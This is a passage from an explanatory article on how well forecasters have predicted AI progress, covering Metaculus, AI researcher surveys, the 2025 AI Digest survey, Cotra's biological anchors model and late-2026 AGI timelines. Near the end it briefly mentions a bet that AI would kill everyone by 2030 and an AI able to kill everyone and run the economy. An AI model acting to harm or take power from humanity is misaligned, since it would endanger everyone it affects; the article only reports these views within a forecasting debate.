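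Across all 69 questions, the percentages were consistent with no bias. When Prieto separated the questions by subject, he found that Metaculus had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. It had also overestimated economic measures, such as the stock market value of technology companies, but by so little that the error could be due to chance.

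One explanation is that AI improved quickly on well-defined tests while its practical effects and the attention it received grew more slowly. Prieto offered this explanation cautiously because some of the other measures had little to do with AI. Several computing questions were about the world's largest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of papers published in six months may depend on conference deadlines. Most questions also closed before or soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so they provide little evidence about the period since.

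These forecasts were only modestly accurate. About 70% did better than treating every value in the allowed range as equally likely, but their average score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all questions of this type on the site. Forecasts for about two years ahead were no worse than those for less than one year ahead. Forecasts that were too bullish were usually far too bullish. The true value fell in the lowest tenth of the predicted range more often than between there and the middle.

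Earlier forecasts may have had a different bias, towards overestimating the pace of progress. In July 2021, Prieto analysed 64 resolved AI questions on Metaculus and found weak, inconclusive signs of this. Prieto also checked 34 resolved questions from a smaller tournament in late 2019 and early 2020, and found no bias in either direction.

### When researchers expected AI to reach 32 milestones

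In 2016 and 2022, AI Impacts asked AI researchers when AI would be able to do 32 specific things, such as fold laundry or write a school essay. *Through a Glass Darkly*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, compares the researchers' median dates with what had happened by 2023. His results are approximate because deciding when an AI first did something takes judgement.

The 352 researchers in the 2016 survey did well. Six milestones came earlier than they had predicted and six came later, and their median date for AI to write a high-school history essay, 2023, was exactly right. Only one milestone fell outside their 90% range, because AI had not beaten the best human players of Angry Birds, a simple video game, by the date they were 90% sure it would.

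Despite the even split, the early and late milestones involved different kinds of task. The early ones included transcribing speech, writing simple Python programs and answering open-ended factual questions. The late ones included folding laundry, providing telephone banking and beating the best human players of StarCraft. People who expected steady progress across all tasks were too cautious about language and code and too bullish about several other tasks.

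In the 2022 survey, mostly different researchers answered the same questions, and the results look much worse. Nine milestones came earlier than their median dates and none came later. But this comparison has the censoring problem in reverse. The earliest median date was 2024, and Alexander graded the answers in 2023, so no milestone could yet have been late.

The size of the errors is better evidence. Eight of the nine milestones came so early that the researchers had given each less than a 10% chance of happening by then. Three of the nine, including winning at poker, had happened before the survey, which may have confused people who assumed that every question was about the future. ChatGPT achieved five more about three months after the survey closed, though the researchers had expected them to take between four and ten years. Since one product achieved all five, this is closer to one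 large surprise than to five separate ones.

Alexander suspects that many researchers chose a waiting time that sounded reasonable instead of working out a date. If a fairly hard task is achieved in 2023, someone who always answers "about six years" will be off by about one year in 2016 and about five in 2022. He found that the typical predicted date moved three years later between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, half the shift expected if researchers had simply repeated the same waiting time.

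The answers fit this theory. In 2016, 15 of the 32 median dates were exactly ten years away, and in 2022, 16 of the 32 were exactly five years away. The surveys asked for probabilities at fixed intervals such as ten years, which may have encouraged round answers. The order in which researchers expected the milestones to be reached correlated only weakly (0.1 to 0.2) with the actual order. If many researchers were picking dates that felt comfortably far away, they were using neither the statistics of past cases nor an understanding of the task, and the good result in 2016 was partly luck.

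Some answers did change a great deal. Between 2016 and 2022, researchers moved their estimate of when AI would match the top competitors in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for university students, from 2051 to 2027. The 2025 Olympiad result came from a different contest, but it makes the 2027 estimate look far more sensible than the 2051 one.

### The survey that got most benchmarks nearly right

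Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked people to forecast AI progress in 2025, and 421 responded. Most had professional or academic experience with AI, usually five years or less. They were unusually bullish, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results.

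| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks; 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
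| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters expected large gains on all five benchmarks. They were almost exactly right about two, too cautious about two others, and too bullish about SWE-bench. Some also gave ranges that they were 80% sure would contain the answer. Between 70% and 87% of these ranges did so for the benchmarks, where the forecasters judged their uncertainty fairly well, but only 58% did for revenue.

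Part of this success came from news that arrived while the survey was open. OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 24%. The combined figure was nearly perfect, but the median forecast from people who answered before the announcement was about 30% too low, and the median from those who answered afterwards was about 10% too high.

People who expected human-level AI by 2030 made more aggressive benchmark forecasts than people who expected it later, but the two groups scored about the same. The second group's slight lead could easily be chance.

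### Errors about practical use

Scored forecasts of benchmark results have mostly been too cautious or nearly right. The record on practical use is shorter and more mixed. The 2025 forecasters expected the three AI companies to earn about half as much as they did, but expected public concern about technology to rise more than fourfold when it rose by about 50%. Metaculus forecasts about the economic side of AI were slightly too bullish.

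The revenue error is especially informative because the forecasters were such enthusiasts. Their starting figure was partly out of date because OpenAI's revenue had grown after August 2024, but this explains only some of the error. Epoch AI estimates that the correct figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters who explained their answers expected revenue to double or triple in a year, which would have brought it to at most $19.2 billion, but it grew almost fivefold.

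These results don't establish that forecasters also underestimate AI's economic effects. A company's revenue measures what customers will pay, and they may pay for tools that barely change their output, as the gap between coding activity and software releases suggests. The survey had no questions about productivity or employment. Some of the XPT's questions for 2030 cover employment and the technology sector's share of the economy, so they will be a better test.

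Forecasters in the 2025 survey also predicted whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models could be. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and OpenAI raised both. Many forecasters had doubted that AI could give useful help to people without expert training. But the ratings record OpenAI's judgement of what its models could do, not harm that has occurred.

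### Whether base rates caused the errors

Superforecasters usually start from base rates, and in the XPT they underestimated AI progress more than experts did. The scores don't establish whether the outside view was the cause, because they don't show how anyone reached a forecast. A superforecaster who gave a low probability to an AI winning Olympiad gold may have looked up how quickly AI had improved on past benchmarks, or may have thought the problems too hard for a computer.

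The right base rate might have raised those forecasts. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that systems often reach the top scores on leading benchmarks within two years of their release. A forecaster who used earlier benchmarks as the reference class would therefore have expected rapid gains on a new benchmark, whereas using ambitious technological promises would have led them to expect little progress.

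*XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares the XPT forecasts of spending on AI with figures from Epoch AI. Superforecasters expected spending on the largest training runs to start from about $35 million and grow by 6% to 11% a year, while Epoch assumed growth of 34% to 91%. Spending takes more than six years to double at 11% a year, but about 13 months at 91%. GPT-3 had cost about $4.6 million to train in 2020, so even by their own starting figure, the superforecasters were predicting that growth would slow sharply.

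The written explanations in the 2025 survey give more direct evidence of how people made their forecasts, although only a few dozen people provided them. The median forecast for Cybench was 20 points too low. Epoch AI found that many of these people had argued that the test was hard instead of extending the existing trend. Others thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores, because those might suggest that their models were dangerous. Both arguments are inside views, because they concern how this particular case works, and both made the forecasts too low.

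On SWE-bench, some forecasters argued from the history of other benchmarks that scores rise quickly once they start to climb. This argument is close to a strict outside view, and it contributed to a forecast that was 7 points too high. Others reached similar answers by pointing out that companies were training their models to do well on this test. The forecast's error was smaller than the one on Cybench.

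Extending a trend would not always have improved a forecast. On ARC-AGI, a test of visual puzzles, the best score rose from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to only 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. A straight line through those scores would have given a forecast of about 6% a year later, but o3 scored more than 75% in December 2024.

Very crude base rates have predicted less accurately than people. Vasco Grilo, a forecaster whose work Alexander describes, compared Metaculus forecasts on yes-or-no questions with Laplace's rule of succession. The forecasts clearly beat the rule, though by less on 56 questions about AI (a difference of 0.88 in score) than on all 1,373 questions (1.25). Metaculus also found that its forecasts comfortably beat simple baselines in its own analysis of AI questions. So forecasters knew something useful about AI beyond how often similar events had occurred, though perhaps less than they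 knew about other subjects. The AI questions may also have been harder.

The choice of questions limits what we can learn from any of these comparisons. Organisers, like the researchers who design benchmarks, favour tests that current systems do badly on but may soon pass, so the scores have a lot of room to rise. They rarely ask about benchmarks that researchers have abandoned. AI Impacts did ask researchers about Angry Birds, and they expected AI to master it sooner than almost anything else on the list. A random sample of tasks might include more neglected tasks like this one and make forecasters look less cautious.

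### Should we raise the forecasts?

Forecasters have often underestimated AI, so many people conclude that we should expect more progress than forecasters predict. This argument is itself an outside view, like Flyvbjerg's correction of railway budgets. Its reference class is past forecasts of AI progress.

The record of AI forecasts is short, and the direction of its errors has already changed once, unlike that of railway budgets, which have long erred in the same direction. In July 2021, the Metaculus record showed weak signs that forecasters were too bullish about AI. Anyone who lowered their forecasts in response would have done even worse than the forecasters in Steinhardt's contest, which was just beginning.

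We can test the opposite correction on the 2025 survey by doubling every gain the forecasters expected, as a reader who remembered the errors of 2021 and 2022 might have done. The adjusted forecast for FrontierMath would have been 78%, against a result of 40.7%. For OSWorld it would have been about 96%, against 72.6%, and for SWE-bench an impossible 121%. Of the five benchmark forecasts, only the one for Cybench would have improved. The revenue forecast would also have improved, rising from $16 billion to $27.3 billion. A smaller correction would have done less harm, but most of the benchmark forecasts needed little correction. On the median benchmark, the actual gain was only about 6% larger than predicted.

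One reason the correction failed is that forecasters had already read about their errors and revised their forecasts. Sarma and colleagues point out that AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier between two surveys a year apart. Correcting revised forecasts for the same 2022 errors counts the evidence twice.

The people who answered the AI Digest survey were much more bullish than the superforecasters of 2022, so their accuracy doesn't show that superforecasters have stopped underestimating progress. The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys experts, superforecasters and the public repeatedly in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) says that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is still substantially underestimating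 progress. That is a reason to raise forecasts from similar experts, at least on benchmarks. But the censoring problem applies here too, so results from before the deadlines will tend to exaggerate how cautious the experts were.

The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the panel has also forecast near-term progress on METR's time horizons. Those forecasts may be hard to score because METR has since changed its tasks, so the same forecast could look too low on the old tasks and about right on the new ones.

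Even with a reliable correction for benchmark forecasts, we would not know how many years to take off a forecast of AGI. Some people expect AGI late because they think scores will rise slowly, and they should reconsider if scores have risen faster than predicted. Others expect scores to rise quickly but think benchmarks are a poor measure of how close we are to AGI, so they could predict every benchmark correctly and still have no reason to change their AGI date. Epoch AI gives the example of Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is decades away.

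## Combining base rates with knowledge of how AI works

Most people who forecast AGI combine past cases with an understanding of today's systems, usually by adjusting a base rate as evidence comes in, averaging several models, or deferring to a group they trust. Each method still requires a judgement about how AI works or whom to believe.

### Adjusting a base rate

The simplest way to adjust a base rate is to work in odds. Suppose someone starts from Davidson's 2021 central estimate of an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, or odds of 8 to 92. They estimate how many times as likely the evidence from AI research would be if AGI were going to arrive by 2036 than if it weren't, and multiply the odds by that ratio.

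| The evidence is ... if AGI is near | New odds | New probability |
|---|---|---|
| ten times as likely | 80 to 92 | 47% |
| three times as likely | 24 to 92 | 21% |
| equally likely | 8 to 92 | 8% |
| a third as likely | 8 to 276 | 3% |

Choosing which row to use requires an inside-view judgement about how AI works, because the calculation doesn't supply the ratio. AI systems now write a lot of software but still do badly at messy practical work. A forecaster who thinks AGI mainly requires more of the same skills might judge this record ten times as likely if AGI is near as if it isn't. Another, who thinks today's systems lack something essential, might expect much the same record either way and choose a ratio close to one.

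The base rate still limits what forecasters can reasonably claim. To get from a base rate of 8% to 90%, a forecaster needs evidence that is about 100 times as likely if AGI is near than if it is not. To get down to 1%, they need evidence that is almost nine times as likely if AGI is not near. We can ask anyone who holds either view to name evidence that strong.

Evidence that a forecaster already expected should hardly change the forecast. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, 80,000 Hours podcast host Wiblin (2026) applies this principle to the year's news. He counted five developments as reasons to expect AGI sooner, including the arrival of useful AI agents about a year earlier than he might have guessed. He was impressed that METR's time horizons kept doubling every four months, but he had expected that, so it didn't change his forecast. He saw AI's continued trouble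 with tasks like running a shop as a reason to expect AGI later. By July, he had brought his forecast forward by about a year overall.

As with the four XPT results, forecasters shouldn't multiply the likelihood ratios for closely related evidence. Rising time horizons and rising scores on Epoch AI's index might each be three times as likely if AGI is near, but they reflect the same improvements. Together they should raise an 8% probability to little more than 21%, whereas multiplying the ratios would raise it to 44%.

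### Averaging several models

Forecasters who can't agree on the best reference class can use several. They weight the model from each class by how relevant it seems, average the forecasts, and then adjust for anything important the models leave out.

Epoch AI published its weights for a set of forecasts from about 2022. Its review covers both AGI and transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Eight staff members rated how much they trusted each of five models.

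| Model | Epoch AI's label | Chance by 2050 | Chance by 2100 | Median year | Average weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's biological anchors | Inside view | 47% | 78% | 2052 | 0.50 |
| Whole brain emulation | Inside view | 25% | 88% | 2064 | 0.03 |
| Davidson's semi-informative priors | Outside view | 11% | 20% | After 2100 | 0.28 |
| Phase transitions | Outside view | 8% | 21% | After 2100 | 0.16 |
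| Insights | Outside view | 8% | 15% | After 3000 | 0.03 |
| **Weighted average** | | **27%** | **54%** | **2089** | |

The whole brain emulation model estimates when computers could simulate a scanned human brain. The phase transitions model uses Hanson's growth modes to estimate how many times the economy will double before the next mode begins. The insights model counts important discoveries in AI and assumes they will keep coming at a steady rate.

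The inside-view models give earlier dates because they assume that more computing power and better versions of known methods will be enough to reach AGI. The outside-view models assign a large probability to AGI needing unforeseen breakthroughs, which could take centuries.

This pattern depends partly on which models the review includes. The review leaves out Roodman's growth curve, a bullish outside view, because Roodman gave no explicit forecast of AI. The phase transitions model produces a date for AI only after someone uses inside-view reasoning to estimate how likely AI is to cause the next growth mode.

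The most common objection to averages like this is that people choose the weights by intuition. Epoch AI's staff gave biological anchors weights ranging from 0.14 to 0.83. The table implies about a 16% chance of AGI by 2050 under the weights of the employee who trusted biological anchors least, and about 41% under those of the employee who trusted them most. Averaging the eight opinions doesn't settle this disagreement.

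Epoch AI warns that the method of averaging can matter even more than the weights. Suppose one model gives a 50% chance and another gives 1%. Their ordinary average is 25.5%. If we instead take the geometric mean of their odds, by multiplying the odds and taking the square root, we get about 9%. Epoch AI used the ordinary average for models because each rests on different assumptions, and a model's weight can represent the chance that its assumptions are right. This assumes that only one model is correct, although the truth may combine parts of several.

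Epoch AI applied the geometric method to forecasts based on people's overall judgement and got a median of 2045, 44 years earlier than the average of the models. It suspects that most of these people were taking an inside view based on recent progress. One of the sources, the forecasting team Samotsvety, moved to much earlier dates after giving more weight to inside-view models.

The judgement-based average also counts some opinions more than once. It includes Metaculus as well as Samotsvety, whose members qualified partly through their record on Metaculus. It includes Cotra's personal forecast, which she derived from her own model, and one by Karnofsky, who drew on several of the models in the table. Because these forecasts share sources, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasts would be.

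The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) has a similar problem. It forecasts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, an AI so valuable that a leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The forecasters extrapolated trends in time horizons, company revenue and the speed-up AI gives programmers, and each chose their own weights for the three methods.

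A simple version of the speed-up method starts from Kokotajlo's estimate that AI made programmers twice as fast in August 2026, a gain of 1 times their speed without it. He expected this gain to double every five months and thought an Automated Coder would make them 20 times as fast, a gain of 19. Getting from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. But he thought the initial speed-up could be as low as roughly 1.04 times, and starting from there gives the spring of 2030.

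Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave basically the same answer, which made him slightly more confident. But the methods share most of a larger model, and according to a footnote, the forecasters may have subconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views. Lifland and Halstead forecast later dates than the model did, to allow for problems they hadn't thought of. Halstead, for instance, put the chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 at 60%, compared with the model's 70%.

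### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020, while at Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra built the model that Epoch AI's staff trusted most. She used several comparisons with biology to estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI. Davidson also used two of these, a human lifetime and animal evolution, and Cotra's estimates from them ran from about 10²⁴ to 10⁵² operations. For other comparisons, she started from the size of the brain or the genome and varied how far ahead the AI would need to plan. She weighted each comparison, then extended trends in spending, the price of computation and the efficiency of training methods to estimate when developers could afford each amount.

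Kokotajlo listed this model under both the inside and outside views. It resembles an outside view because it extends measured trends and compares AI with an existing system, the brain, without describing how a thinking machine would work. But no earlier machine has matched the brain, so there is no base rate for how much computation that takes, and the model is mostly an inside view.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, mentions one attempt to test comparisons with biology, which compared natural objects with their artificial counterparts in past cases where the answer was already known. He thinks the method "kinda sorta works", but he calls the evidence thin and would want more comparisons from different decades. Those would bring the brain comparison much closer to a strict outside view.

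Yudkowsky thought the whole approach was unsound. He summarises his reply to Cotra in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (Yudkowsky, 2025) as "You don't know, I don't know, your premises are clearly false". If pressed, he would add that her dates were too late. He doubted that we can infer how much computation an AI needs from the amount used by evolution or the brain. He also expected that if the current method was going to take until the 2050s, researchers would find a new one before then.

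Rough estimates can work well when each guess is off by a factor of about two, because some of the errors cancel. But *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) argues that averaging doesn't help if the process that produces the guesses is faulty. Over 90% of the computation in Cotra's evolution estimate comes from nematodes, a kind of worm. The post argues that this should have made readers distrust her other estimates too.

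Scott Alexander defends the model in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). He found that the highest and lowest estimates roughly cancel out, so using only the most plausible comparison, a human brain planning hours or days ahead, barely changes the date. He attributes the failure of the 2050s forecast mainly to how Cotra estimated the efficiency of training methods.

She had relied mostly on the image-recognition study that Davidson also used, in which efficiency improved by about 70% a year. She lowered this to about 30% because she thought researchers could improve faster on a narrow test than on a general goal. Efficiency actually improved by about 200% a year. She also made smaller errors in the same direction, so she expected the effective computation available for training to grow 3.6 times a year, when it grew 10.7 times.

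Small differences in a yearly growth rate compound quickly. If AGI needs a trillion times the effective computation of 2020, developers would get there in about 22 years at 3.6 times a year, and in under 12 at 10.7 times. Cotra's full model is more complicated, but the same correction has a similar effect on a version that Davidson published in 2023, which includes AI's help with research. The newer growth figures move that version's median from 2043 to 2030.

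Cotra had already moved her own median to 2040 in 2022. Nobody has built AGI yet, so 2052 could still be right. But the model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical forecasts. Alexander agrees with an earlier critic, Marius Hobbhahn, that the model was overconfident because it used single values for efficiency and the price of computation instead of ranges.

The two sides disagree about whether Yudkowsky's reasons also proved correct. Alexander thinks AI improved mostly through the growth in computation that Cotra described, without the new method Yudkowsky expected. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence* replies that AI companies have since learned to improve answers by letting a system reason for longer, the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind.

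### Deferring to a group

A forecaster who doesn't trust their own judgement of the evidence can adopt the forecast of people with more knowledge or better track records, but they then have to choose which group to follow.

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public were the most cautious, as in earlier tournaments. AI experts were also too cautious but did better. Most of the people who expected too much were leaders of AI companies. Todd calls their error small and says a reader who took "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done pretty well. But in a long-range forecast, underestimating the time needed by up to a factor of three is a significant error. Company leaders also have a commercial interest in bold predictions, and 18 months is a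 short record.

Groups may contain less independent judgement than their size suggests. In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, Shah recalls that some communities deferred heavily to Open Philanthropy's views on AI, while others deferred to Yudkowsky's. He thinks both underestimated how much they deferred. If a hundred people took their dates from Cotra's report, the average of those dates would be little better than the report's own forecast.

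### Where forecasters stand in late 2026

Well-known forecasts now range from 2027 to the middle of the century, partly because they predict different things. The earliest comes from the AI Futures Project's update of 10 November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The Forecasting Research Institute's figures come from its June report on experts' and superforecasters' timelines, and Metaculus's come from its list of AGI questions in July.

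| Forecast | What has to happen | Condition | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | A company would rather have only AI researchers than only the world's best human ones | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Probably 2027 |
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | One system passes a Turing test, does well on school mathematics and language puzzles, and plays an old video game | None | August 2028 |
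| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | One system passes a longer Turing test, does well on exams and coding problems, and can assemble a model car | None | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AI beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Most of the panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | The same | 2050 |

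The institute's dates sound earlier than they are because they are conditional. The panel's median estimate is an 80% chance that most members will agree AGI exists before 2100, and the experts' median date of 2050 assumes this happens. Together, these figures imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050. The definition of AGI also explains some of the gap with the AI Futures Project, because a company could replace its AI researchers long before AI outperformed strong professionals in every office job.

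In October 2022, the median Metaculus forecast for the arrival of AGI was 2039, according to Epoch AI's review. Forecasters have brought that date forward by about seven years in less than four years.

The AI Futures Project relies mostly on evidence from inside AI companies. In April, the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. Until November, he gave a 50% chance that AI researchers like those described in the table would arrive before 2029. Then METR reported that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues calculated that this put AI's effect on research five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. All of them now expect such AI researchers in 2027. They published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors, but doubted that any would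 change the main conclusion.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz agrees that forecasts should move earlier but puts the chance of this happening in 2027 below 50%. He thinks some people are overreacting to METR's report because they hadn't taken the companies' earlier statements seriously enough. Anyone who already believed those statements should have found little surprising in the report.

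Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who works on AI governance for the US government, wrote in March that the arrival of transformative AI within one to four years was consistent with existing trends. He pointed out that forecasters no longer had strong measurements showing that it was not coming soon. The lack of such measurements is a reason to take early dates seriously, but not positive evidence for them.

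Sceptics doubt that progress on well-defined tasks will carry over to everything else. Naam uses his figures on real work at OpenAI and Google to argue that the AI Futures Project's forecasts are far too bullish. LeCun calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (September 2026). If he is right, even a steep trend in these models' scores is weak evidence of when AGI will arrive.

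Views based on how current systems behave can also change quickly. Wiblin recalls that in October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and thought it would take a decade to make them work. Two months later, after trying newer ones, Karpathy compared them to a powerful alien tool that was transforming his profession.

Wiblin himself finds fully automated AI research plausible by 2028 but also sees a real chance that it takes until the mid-2030s. He gives four reasons:

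- nobody knows how many different skills an AI needs before it can improve itself without people;
- current systems may lack abilities that are hard to train, such as original insight or learning from a few examples;
- practice on tasks that a program can check may not improve performance on tasks that it can't;
- a shortage of computing power could hold research back even if AI did all of the human work.

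These are all inside-view questions. Base rates can give us reason to leave room for delays, but we can't use them to work out whether practice at coding makes a system better at managing people.

### The argument over past caution

As forecasts moved earlier, people began to argue about who had been too cautious and why. In *The AI people have been right a lot* (Matthews, 2026), former Vox journalist Dylan Matthews blames his rules of thumb for making him too cautious. In 2015 he wrote that effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good as efficiently as possible, was giving too much attention to a technology that didn't exist. He had assumed that if AI were so important, computer scientists, banks and insurers would already be preparing for it. He also distrusted anything that sounded like futurism.

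Matthews now thinks those institutions were worse at prediction, or less interested in it, than he had believed. He gives more weight to the people who took AI seriously early on, and cites the accurate forecasts that Cotra and the forecaster Peter Wildeford made for 2025. He still doubts that AI will raise economic growth to 30% a year, but he no longer dismisses the idea.

His account has some limits. He now works for the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, which has long funded work on AI risk. He also picked out forecasters after seeing that they did well, although he acknowledges that an earlier group of futurists, the Extropians, sometimes got things badly wrong. His old rules, deferring to mainstream institutions and distrusting strange claims, were not outside views in the strict sense, and a base rate like Davidson's would not have justified dismissing AI.

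Yudkowsky's more serious accusation is that Open Philanthropy treated AGI as about 30 years away, put the chance of AI ruining humanity at about 10% or less, and let these beliefs control its funding. Its acknowledgement of a 10% chance of AGI by 2036 did not satisfy him. He compares it to an expert in an expensive suit telling passengers on a sinking ship that it has a 10% chance of sinking within a week. He thinks such reassurance makes people less likely to head for the lifeboats.

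Shah agreed that Yudkowsky's summary of the foundation's beliefs around 2020 was fair, but he doubted that those beliefs had much effect on its technical grants. People who want to reduce AI risk usually plan for advanced AI to arrive early anyway, because they have more influence if it does. Shah also remembered a foundation employee who refused to tell his research group their views, so that the group wouldn't adopt them. Buck Shlegeris, who founded the AI safety group Redwood Research, thought most of the foundation's AI safety money had gone to work aimed at scenarios with earlier arrival and higher risk than Yudkowsky described.

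Karnofsky, who oversaw the foundation's work on AI risk from 2016 to 2022, conceded more about the forecasts. In 2021 he put the chance of transformative AI by 2060 at 50%. By the time of the exchange, he thought the chance was above 50% by about 2031. But he argued that good decisions don't always need accurate forecasts. At the time, he thought a 10% to 50% chance by 2036 was reason enough for urgent action, and that range was more bullish than most people's views. He also believed that some of the choices favoured by people who expected transformative AI sooner, such as spending less on policy, would have been worse.

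Yudkowsky replied to Shlegeris that money given "just in case" tends to pay for papers that do more harm than good. So even if everyone agreed that the foundation's dates were too late, they would still disagree about what it should have funded.

The outside view only partly explains those dates. The 30-year estimate came from Cotra's model, which Epoch AI classes as an inside view, and the model's largest error was in a technical estimate of training efficiency. Davidson's outside-view model gave much later dates, but it also supported the foundation's decision to take arrival by 2036 seriously.

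One commenter questioned whether Yudkowsky's own forecasts were better than Cotra's. In 2017 Yudkowsky bet Caplan, at even odds, that AI would kill everyone by 2030, though he said the bet wasn't very serious. A joking post in December 2022 suggested about 2028. Yudkowsky answered that saying "I don't know" is better than saying a lot of things that are wrong. The commenter calculated that Yudkowsky will have been closer than Cotra if an AI able to kill everyone and run the economy by itself arrives before 2037, and put the chance of that at about 55%.
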